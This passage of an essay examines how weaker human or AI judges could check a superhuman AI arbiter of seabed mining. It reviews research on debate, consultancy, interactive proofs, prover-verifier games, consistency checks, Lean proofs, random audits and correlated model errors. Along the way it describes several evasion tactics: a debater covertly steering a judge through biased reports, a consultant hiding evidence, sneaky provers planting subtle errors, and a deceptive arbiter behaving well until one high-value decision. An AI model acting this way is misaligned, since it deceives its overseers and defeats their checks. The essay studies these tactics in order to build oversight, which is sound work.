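Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. These probabilities add up to certainty that a factor exists, and the prover can't show that any of them is wrong, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. So the estimator can defeat the argument without finding the flaw.

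An estimator could also use this tactic against a sound argument. If a proof has 1,000 essential steps, all true, the estimator might give each a probability of 99.9%. That is too close to 100% for the prover to show that it is wrong, but if the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be only 37%. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't much affect the conclusion. As Holland and colleagues summarise the result, an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. An argument that mining harms sponges would probably be stable if it rested on ten separate lines of evidence, but a chain of 1,000 inferences about fairness, each depending on the last, probably would not be.

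### Winning honestly with another aim

A system can influence the judge even in a debate that reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe may have many pieces of true evidence to choose from. If the debater favors those that point to neglected maintenance, the judge also learns something about who is to blame, which nobody asked her to decide.

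They measured how much a debater could reveal this way in doubly-efficient debate. To signal a hidden fact with two possible values, the debater shifts every probability it reports slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If each shift is smaller than 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. The information the transcript carries about the fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals almost everything about the fact. When K is 1, a shift of 1/2,400 is within this limit, and a few million steps would reveal a good deal.

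The study examines what a transcript reveals and does not test whether a judge would be misled, though it is easy to imagine how one might be. In a debate over whether sediment harms sponges, for example, one system might win with accurate evidence taken wherever possible from accidents involving a single company's machines. The delegates would reach the right conclusion about sediment, but they might also come to distrust that company just before deciding who should receive licences.

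Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent object when a debater's reports drift persistently in one direction over many steps. In their analysis, a debater that reports straightforwardly then wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one that keeps shifting its reports beyond the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge must do more work, and the check catches only this kind of signal. It would be harder to define a neutral selection of accidents against which to measure a debater's drift.

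### Questioning a single system

Most people who question an AI system today have no second system arguing against it. Researchers who compare this arrangement with debate call it consultancy, where one system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when such a conversation can justify accepting an answer, even if the person knows nothing about how the system works internally. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

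In the main example, a system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for instance that a certain speaker's two sessions do not overlap. She picks one at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If at least one of the J requirements fails, she has at least a one in J chance of picking a failure, regardless of how the system answers.

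People also make mistakes when they check things. If q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time a check passes. She rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. The chance that she ever accepts a faulty schedule is at most δ.

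These checks can be too weak to be useful. If there are 100 requirements and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, a schedule must pass more than 300 checks to bring her risk of accepting a faulty one down to 5%, but she may have time for only 20. Her mistakes can also make her reject a good schedule. Even if the system always answers perfectly, the method guarantees a good schedule only a 12% chance of passing 20 checks.

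A better test can make the method practical. A person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both the tables and the claimed result by a random column of zeros and ones. If the result contains a mistake, the two answers will differ at least half the time. Using plausible but invented figures for human error, Zhang and colleagues calculated that five such tests would let through at most 3.3% of false results and accept at least 91% of true ones. Doing the whole multiplication by hand would let through up to 6.2% of false results, because a person is more likely to make a mistake.

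A scheduling conflict affects one or two requirements, whereas the random column mixes every entry, so one mistake has a good chance of showing up. With such a test, the states could question a single system about the formula. Nobody knows how to put an argument about sponges and landlocked countries into a form that can be tested this way, but that isn't necessary if a rival system can locate the flaw.

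### Early experiments

In most early experiments on debate, judges answered questions about a text. In the first of these, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and the judge did better after debate than after consultancy. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness.

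These results are encouraging, but they depend on the judges lacking only the text. The judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had seen it, so a debater could help simply by quoting the right passage. In some of their 2024 experiments, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same material as the debaters. Debate then did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. The states are closer to the position of these judges, because they already have the formula and its reasons.

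### 507 people and a set of unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. The five experiments involved a total of 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. There were ten questions on each of ten scientific and technical subjects, such as quantum computers and nuclear fusion.

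Each participant first chose between two general claims, such as that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. They then answered a specific question about the same subject by choosing between two statements and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. One statement might be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it had only funded exploratory research. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate in which each side made three contributions of up to 100 words, and answered the specific question again. In another experiment, participants questioned a single consultant, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Some participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject.

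| Procedure | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, followed by a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way. Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The overall gain was statistically significant, but the smaller gain on related questions was not.

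The comparison with consultancy is worrying for anyone who relies on conversation with a single system, because participants became much more confident after consultancy but no more accurate. After debate, their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. Of all participants who had read a debate on the question they were answering, including those in the group experiments, 61% were right. The figure was 75% among those whose confidence was at least 85.

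But the debate result is modest. The judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the false statements were plausible, and ended at 57.6%, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing with only 92 people. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The study gives good evidence that people moved towards the truth, but much weaker evidence that they reached it reliably.

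Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have voted. They sorted 216 people who had read a debate into 72 sets of three who had read the same one. Majority voting would have raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges would have raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any human procedure. These figures come from regrouping existing answers, and the voters never met. In a separate experiment, small groups read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

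Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. When instructed to hold a mistaken general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of the specific questions correctly before debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. AI judges may have gained less than people because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. If so, it is less promising as a way to change a settled belief.

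The study also has limits that matter for verifying an arbiter. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The questions were hard because participants didn't know the facts, but no one needed a long chain of reasoning to understand the answers.

### Using debate to train AI

Debate could also influence what AI systems learn, because a judge's verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the judge accepts a bad argument, the model learns to produce more arguments like it.

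*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic could help a weak AI judge label answers correctly, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed before the judge labelled the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, there was no critic. Unlike many earlier studies, this one did not force models to defend answers they had rejected, which made consultancy a fairer baseline for debate.

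The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of strong and weak models and made no detectable difference for the other two. With simpler instructions, the gain for one of those three pairs fell to about 7 points. Where debate helped, judges improved mostly by endorsing fewer wrong answers.

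Debate seemed to help when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection itself instead of just reporting it. This pattern comes from only five pairs, so it is a hypothesis. If it is right, a superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition in the seabed case, but the delegates might fail the second, because an objection they can't check is only another expert's opinion to them. The judges also did about as well without the rebuttals, so one independent criticism may provide most of the benefit.

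Researchers don't yet know whether training on debate makes models more truthful. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training improved models' mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another study that year found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

Some researchers would rather have the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models to look for the exact point on which they disagreed and allowed each to change its position. On difficult exam questions where the models had started with different answers, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate. But the method relies on both models to report their reasoning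 honestly, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest model would be a problem for it as well as for debate.

### When the gap grows

An arbiter far wiser than any human would surpass its judge by more than the systems in these experiments surpassed theirs. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how the size of such a gap affects oversight. They used Elo ratings, a chess system that predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent when they play each other. The researchers had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, the party game Mafia, and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. Elasky and colleagues report that, for a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but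 in every game it succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system, which helps them supervise a stronger one, and so on. This keeps the gap between supervisor and supervised system small at each step, but errors can accumulate. If there are five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole process works 59% of the time.

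How well a weaker judge can check a stronger system depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the gap between the systems. Zhang and colleagues analysed conversations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its questioning was no longer a useful check. A stronger pair of models did better on the harder test, where the judge accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

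In further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to deliberately defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted between 6% and 9% of them. That would be a high risk for a permanent division of the seabed, even if delegates could judge the formula as well as Haiku judged the science.

### Disputes about values

These experiments use questions with known answers because researchers could not otherwise tell whether the judge was right. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised subjects partly for this reason. They mention one earlier debate experiment that used subjective questions, but it measured how persuasive the debaters were. Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover contested judgements. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether debate would help the states with the hardest part of the seabed question.

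Debate could probably settle some of it. If A says that the formula gives fair weight to incomes and species, B can challenge the forecasts of how many species will die and how much money poor countries will receive. B might also show that the formula closes one region to save a species at a cost of $5 million a year but does not do the same elsewhere, even though A can't name a relevant difference between the two cases. A delegate could recognise this inconsistency without a theory of what a species is worth.

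But once the debaters have dealt with the facts and the inconsistencies, delegates still have to choose between an extra billion dollars a year for poor countries and 200 species. Two delegates could choose differently without either misunderstanding anything. In the case of the 1,024 payments, any two careful judges would have read the same number.

The theory of debate deals with this by treating human judgements as the standard of correctness. On that view, a debate before each delegate shows what follows from that delegate's own values. This could be very useful, since people often fail to see what their values imply. But a delegate who disagreed with the arbiter about ends would rule against it at the last step, even if its judgement was better.

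Some judgements of value may also not divide into smaller ones. The total of 1,024 payments depends only on the payments, but a delegate who considers 200 species one at a time might agree that losing each one is acceptable in exchange for a new hospital, and still be appalled by a plan that loses all 200. The winner of the debate could then depend on whether the question is divided. The delegate would have to decide whether to trust her judgement of the parts or of the whole, and she can't settle that by dividing the question again.

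### When both debaters are wrong

Even on a purely factual question, what the judge learns from a debate depends on how the losing side lost. If B points to a figure in A's argument and the judge finds that A invented it, she has good evidence against the argument, though A's conclusion might still be true for other reasons. If B loses because it found no flaw, she has learned only that B could not find one she would accept.

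Suppose there is an even chance that the formula contains a serious mistake. B would find and demonstrate such a mistake 80% of the time, and the judge never accepts a false objection. If the formula survives the debate, the probability that it is sound rises to 83%. But if B is prone to half of the mistakes that A might make, and so overlooks them, its chance of exposing a mistake falls to 40%. The probability that a formula that survives the debate is sound then rises only to 63%.

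Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, which is a natural way to make them equal in ability. This works in their experiment because the researchers assigned one side the true statement, but nobody could do that in the seabed case. If both systems estimated that sponges recover from mining in 50 years when they need 500, B might attack the formula's treatment of landlocked countries for hours without mentioning recovery times.

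A contest between two complete proposals can also mislead the judge. If A wants to close a third of the seabed and B a quarter, a judge who finds a fatal flaw in B's case has no reason to conclude that a third is right. A critic that only has to object avoids this problem because it need not defend an alternative. Two systems that cooperate can also settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Their analysis covers only cases in which at least one system starts with the right answer.

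The states could let other challengers join, such as marine biologists, governments that would lose under the formula, and AI systems from rival companies. The delegates could also plant mistakes in practice arguments and count how many the challengers find. If several challengers missed the same mistake, that would suggest their failure to object to the real formula is weak evidence that it is sound.

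## Indirect checks and what they add up to

A debate over the seabed formula can end in the wrong verdict if every challenger overlooks the same mistake, so the states can also look for signs of trouble that people can recognise without knowing the right answer. An indirect check tests something that tends to accompany good judgement, such as consistency, rather than the judgement itself. Many of these checks need few resources, and a few work however capable the system is, but judging how much evidence a pass provides takes some care.

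### Contradictions between answers

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup can't also give it a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, because it has to do the second to do the first. Someone who knows nothing about football can see that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a method for testing systems that surpass their examiners. They wrote it like this:

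P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Each x is a question and f(x) is the system's answer. P is a relation between the questions, for example that the event in the first can't happen without the event in the second. Q is the relation that must then hold between the answers, here that the first probability is no higher than the second. An examiner searches for questions that satisfy P but whose answers violate Q.

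"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, gives consistent evaluations. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that allowed White to force checkmate. Its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% before the move to zero after it, so even a beginner could tell from the two numbers that one of them was badly wrong.

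Such failures become rarer as a system improves. When Leela examined eight times as many continuations, failures fell to between a third and a seventh of their previous number. But an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing did. Access to a model's internals also helped find them. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

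They also asked GPT-4 to forecast events. The table shows how often its answers to related questions seriously contradicted one another, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to answer each question together with its opposite.

| Requirement | Ordinary instructions | Told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
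| Rewordings of a question should get the same probability | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional forecasts should obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 is an old model and a much worse forecaster than today's best models, so these rates are out of date, but the difference between the columns still matters. The instruction removed most of the contradictions it targeted and none of the others. Fluri and colleagues treat this as only a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that a system could learn to pass every existing consistency test and still fail a new one.

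Their last experiment is the closest to the seabed case. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail, then made the records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Even people who disagree about who should get bail agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it.

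The states could test their arbiter in the same way. They could swap the names of two countries and see whether the shares of the proceeds change, or tell the system that a survey has found more rare species at a site and see whether it becomes more likely to approve mining there. If a share grew whenever it went to the system makers' home country, the states would have good reason to reject the formula.

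A pass is much less informative than a failure. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question meets all three requirements in the table without knowing anything about the subject, and an arbiter could be perfectly consistent while giving no weight to sponges. The test also becomes less reliable when the examiner has to judge whether two cases are alike. A delegate may see a contradiction between the rulings on two sites because she missed a difference that the arbiter noticed. Fluri and colleagues also note that their method doesn't yet allow for forecasts that affect what they predict, as in the nickel example.

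### Proofs that a computer checks

A system can pass any number of consistency tests and still get its next answer wrong. With a machine-checked proof, by contrast, a person or system writes every definition and step of an argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the computer accepts the proof, the conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the premises, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

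OpenAI used this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

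By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, but he worried that some of the majority without a Lean proof would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The verified results aren't reliable evidence about the rest, since OpenAI may have formalised the easier ones first.

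Mathematicians have to read the remaining proofs themselves, which is slow and uncertain. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged in February, about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Sometimes even experts can't establish it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of the colleague's favourite problems. With a Lean proof, the colleague could have been sure of the result without understanding the manuscript any better. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that confirming a proof is valid and understanding the ideas behind it are separate stages of research.

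Formal verification would be very valuable to the states because it deals with incomprehensible reasoning better than any other check. A computer could check an argument of a billion steps, which no person would live long enough to read. It could even check steps that use a concept no human can grasp, provided the system could define that concept in the formal language. The states could then be certain of the conclusion, and their delegates would need to understand only the statement of it.

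### Reading the theorem

The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, a convention that mathematicians find convenient. The arbiter might prove that damage per tonne of ore will stay below an agreed limit at every site. If the machines tear up the sea floor at one site and recover no ore, damage per tonne there equals zero, so the site meets the limit however badly it is damaged. The proof contains no mistake, and a delegate who read only an English summary would have no reason to suspect a problem.

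Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, though this is far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced an earlier batch of results in August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file in that release that lists the twelve main results and the axioms each one uses. To check the translation, a person has to read the twelve statements and the definitions behind them, but can skip most of the 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

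People also need to read the premises. If the arbiter assumes that life on the sea floor recovers in 50 years, Lean will accept that premise and check only what follows from it. Contradictory premises are even worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. An arbiter could use them to prove both that its formula saves every species and that it saves none.

The countries would most like a proof that the division is just, but Lean can't check one until someone defines "just" in Lean's formal language. One definition might require that no other division leave the poorest country better off, and another that no country prefer another's share to its own. Lean could check a proof that the formula meets either definition. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, but countries that disagree about the division will usually also disagree about what "just" means. If the arbiter chooses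 the definition, the countries need some other reason to trust that choice.

Proofs could still settle many questions. The arbiter might prove that the payments never exceed the proceeds, or that no country falls below an agreed minimum at any nickel price within a certain range. It could also prove that the formula gives the same share to any two countries with the same figures. That would be better than testing the formula by swapping countries' names, because a proof covers every case and not just the swaps an examiner has time to try.

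### Training a system to be easy to check

Most arguments about the seabed will never be formal enough to check in Lean. Developers might instead train a system to give reasons that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI using school-level mathematics problems.

Researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several different ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at telling good solutions from bad ones.

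The researchers then set up a game between the large model, called the prover, and a second, much smaller model, called the verifier. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when instructed to be helpful, and with wrong solutions when instructed to be sneaky. The researchers train the verifier on solutions of both kinds until it can tell them apart, then train the prover against the improved verifier, and repeat the cycle.

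Over several rounds, the sneaky solutions went from obvious errors to subtle ones, such as a mistake in turning a sentence into an equation, and the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people could check them about as easily as those of the original, weaker model. This is encouraging because solutions that a small model could check also turned out to be easier for people to check, even though the training used no human judgements of clarity.

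The helpful prover ended up much more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The tax could be severe for an arbiter whose advantage lies in reasoning that humans can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest one possible remedy, which is to let one model find the answer and another write the argument for it. They think they may have overstated the tax by making a single model do both.

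The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. The settings may have been at fault, but the researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the game to work. Nobody knows where the gap between delegates and an arbiter wiser than any human would fall on this scale.

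The method also requires an answer key, because the trainers must know which solutions are wrong to reward the sneaky prover. The states have no answer key for the seabed, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether learning to argue clearly in one subject carries over to another.

### Auditing decisions at random

The arbiter in the seabed system might issue 1,000 mining licences a year. The states can't study them all in depth, but they can draw 50 by public lottery once the licences are final and give each to a team of specialists for several months. As with the conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues describe, an arbiter that doesn't know which decisions the auditors will examine can't limit its good behaviour to those.

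Let f be the share of decisions that the states audit, d the probability that auditors recognise a bad decision when they examine it, and k the number of bad decisions. The chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − fd)^k

If 20 of the arbiter's licence decisions are bad and auditors examine 5% of all its decisions, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one bad decision, provided they recognise every one they see. The chance falls to 40% if they recognise half of the bad decisions they see, and to 10% if they recognise one in ten. Auditors who recognise half would have to examine about 28% of all licence decisions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad one.

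These figures assume 20 bad decisions. With only one, the chance of catching it is 5% at best. An arbiter with bad aims would therefore have reason to behave perfectly on every small licence and cheat once, on the most valuable site. The states could counter this by always auditing the largest decisions and using the lottery to choose which of the others to audit.

If the states need only a single permanent ruling, they will audit it, and the formula then reduces to d. Random audits help when auditors don't have time to check every ruling, but more auditing won't help much if the auditors can't recognise a mistake in reasoning beyond their grasp.

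Auditors also reject good decisions. On average, the 50 audited licences would include one bad licence and 49 sound ones. If the auditors recognise half of the bad licences and reject a tenth of the sound ones, they will raise about ten false alarms for every bad licence they catch. False alarms could be common when the arbiter is wiser than its auditors, because a licence may look wrong to people who have missed the reason for it. Each alarm would need a second hearing, perhaps a debate over the auditors' specific objection.

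Giving each specialist a small piece of the argument might speed up an audit, but their verdicts may not combine reliably. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The proof checker Lean can check a proof piece by piece because its rules leave no room for such variation.

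### Mistakes that AI systems share

The states could save time by having other AI systems do the auditing, or by asking several systems for their own answers and following the majority. As with the disciples in Goldman's example, the systems' agreement is little evidence that an answer is right unless they would have disagreed about a wrong one. Researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

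*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But a novice who sees two systems agree can't tell whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

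More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The systems that the states would most want to consult are therefore the least useful as checks on one another. Choosing models from different companies helps only a little, since two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes just two to seven percentage points more often than two from different companies, after controlling for other features. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

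Newer results are consistent with this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

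Even a unanimous answer can be wrong, and a novice who received it would consider the matter settled. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. On one, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did.

Kim and colleagues also tried grading models against another model's answers. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because they lost marks wherever they were right and the grader was wrong. Ordinary AI systems would therefore be poor at grading a much better arbiter.

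A simulation in the same study shows that using many reviewers may add little. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with only about 0.3% if the models had judged independently. A government that sent the seabed formula to 20 AI reviewers might similarly receive something much closer to one opinion than to 20 independent ones.

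### Adding up the evidence

None of these checks is conclusive alone, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose a wise arbiter would pass a check 90% of the time and an unwise one 30% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the arbiter is wise by 0.9/0.3, or three. A state that began with even odds should be 75% confident after one pass. If the arbiter passes three such checks, and the checks are independent, the odds rise to 27 to one and the state should be about 96% confident.

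If the checks are fully correlated, an arbiter that passes one passes them all, so the second and third add nothing and the state's confidence that the arbiter is wise should stay at 75%. Three panels of AI auditors with the same blind spots might come close to this. If an unwise arbiter is deceptive and passes as often as a wise one would, passing doesn't change the odds, and the state's confidence should stay at 50% however many checks it runs.

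In practice, a state would not know which kind of unwise arbiter it might face. Suppose it starts by assigning a 50% chance that the arbiter is wise, 40% that it is unwise but honest, and 10% that it is deceptive and passes checks as often as a wise one. After three independent passes, the chance that the arbiter is wise rises to 81%, and the chance that it is unwise but honest falls to about 2%. But the chance that it is deceptive also rises, from 10% to 16%. Further checks of the same kind could never raise the state's confidence that the arbiter is wise above 83%.

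A check aimed at deception would help more. If researchers search the system for hidden aims, with a 75% chance of finding one that exists and no false alarms, a clean result raises the chance that the arbiter is wise from 81% to 93%. The states should therefore look for checks that catch different faults, even if each check is imperfect. A lottery of licences may expose a bias that the arbiter applies with perfect consistency, and swapping the names of countries may expose favouritism that auditors would excuse when reviewing licences one at a time.

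Each added check also makes a wise arbiter more likely to fail at least one. In this example it passes all three only 73% of the time, so states that insisted on a perfect score would reject more than a quarter of wise arbiters. They could instead count a failure as evidence against the arbiter. An unwise arbiter is seven times as likely to fail a check as a wise one, so after two passes and a failure, a state that began 50% confident that the arbiter was wise would be 56% confident. This approach suits checks that measure tendencies, but a proven contradiction between two rulings means that at least one is wrong, whatever the other checks found.

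### When passing becomes the aim

The 30% chance of passing a check in this calculation applies to unwise systems that nobody has tried to make pass. But developers want their systems to pass, and their efforts can make a check worthless even if nobody intends to deceive. An unwise system has a 2.7% chance of passing all three independent checks, but a developer who builds 100 different versions and submits the best has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that passes, even if every version is unwise.

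Training can have the same effect as selecting among versions. In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues stopped rewarding the prover for correct solutions and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. AI researchers call this "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Retraining the verifier on the convincing but incorrect solutions generally made it harder to fool, and larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to become resistant. But people's ability to judge the solutions did not improve significantly.

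A Lean proof holds up much better under this kind of pressure. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published 372 families of results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland has called on the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect whether a Lean proof is valid, but they matter when judging the unverified manuscripts. A process that keeps whatever looks convincing will also keep some convincing mistakes, so outsiders need to know how much it discarded. Even with Lean, a system under pressure to produce theorems might choose statements that are easy to prove and sound more impressive than they are.

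The states could protect their other checks by keeping some secret, or by choosing them only after the developer has finished the system. But each secret check works properly only once. If a system fails and the developer revises and resubmits it, the revision may have corrected the system's judgement or only the failure that the check found, and repeating the check can't show which. The states would need a new check each time, and an arbiter that understood the delegates well enough might predict the next one.

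## Whether legitimacy requires that people can recognise it

Suppose the seabed system is as wise as its makers claim and its formula is the best available, but no check can establish this. The delegates have tested its consistency, audited its licences and listened to debates, and the results fit a mediocre arbiter almost as well as a wise one. Does the system have a right to settle the matter, even though nobody can tell that it does?

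Some philosophers think an arbiter is legitimate only if the people under it can find out that it is. Others think a right to rule can exist without anyone recognising it, much as a will can be valid before anyone finds it.

This right could take a stronger or a weaker form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes political authority as a power to impose duties by issuing directives. If the seabed formula has that power, a country that mines a closed site does wrong even if no patrol ever finds its ships. The encyclopedia also mentions a weaker version, in which people have no duty to obey but must not interfere with enforcement. The country would then only have to let a patrol turn its ships back.

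### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. He answers with the service conception, on which an authority must help its subjects do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, and Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, set out its conditions.

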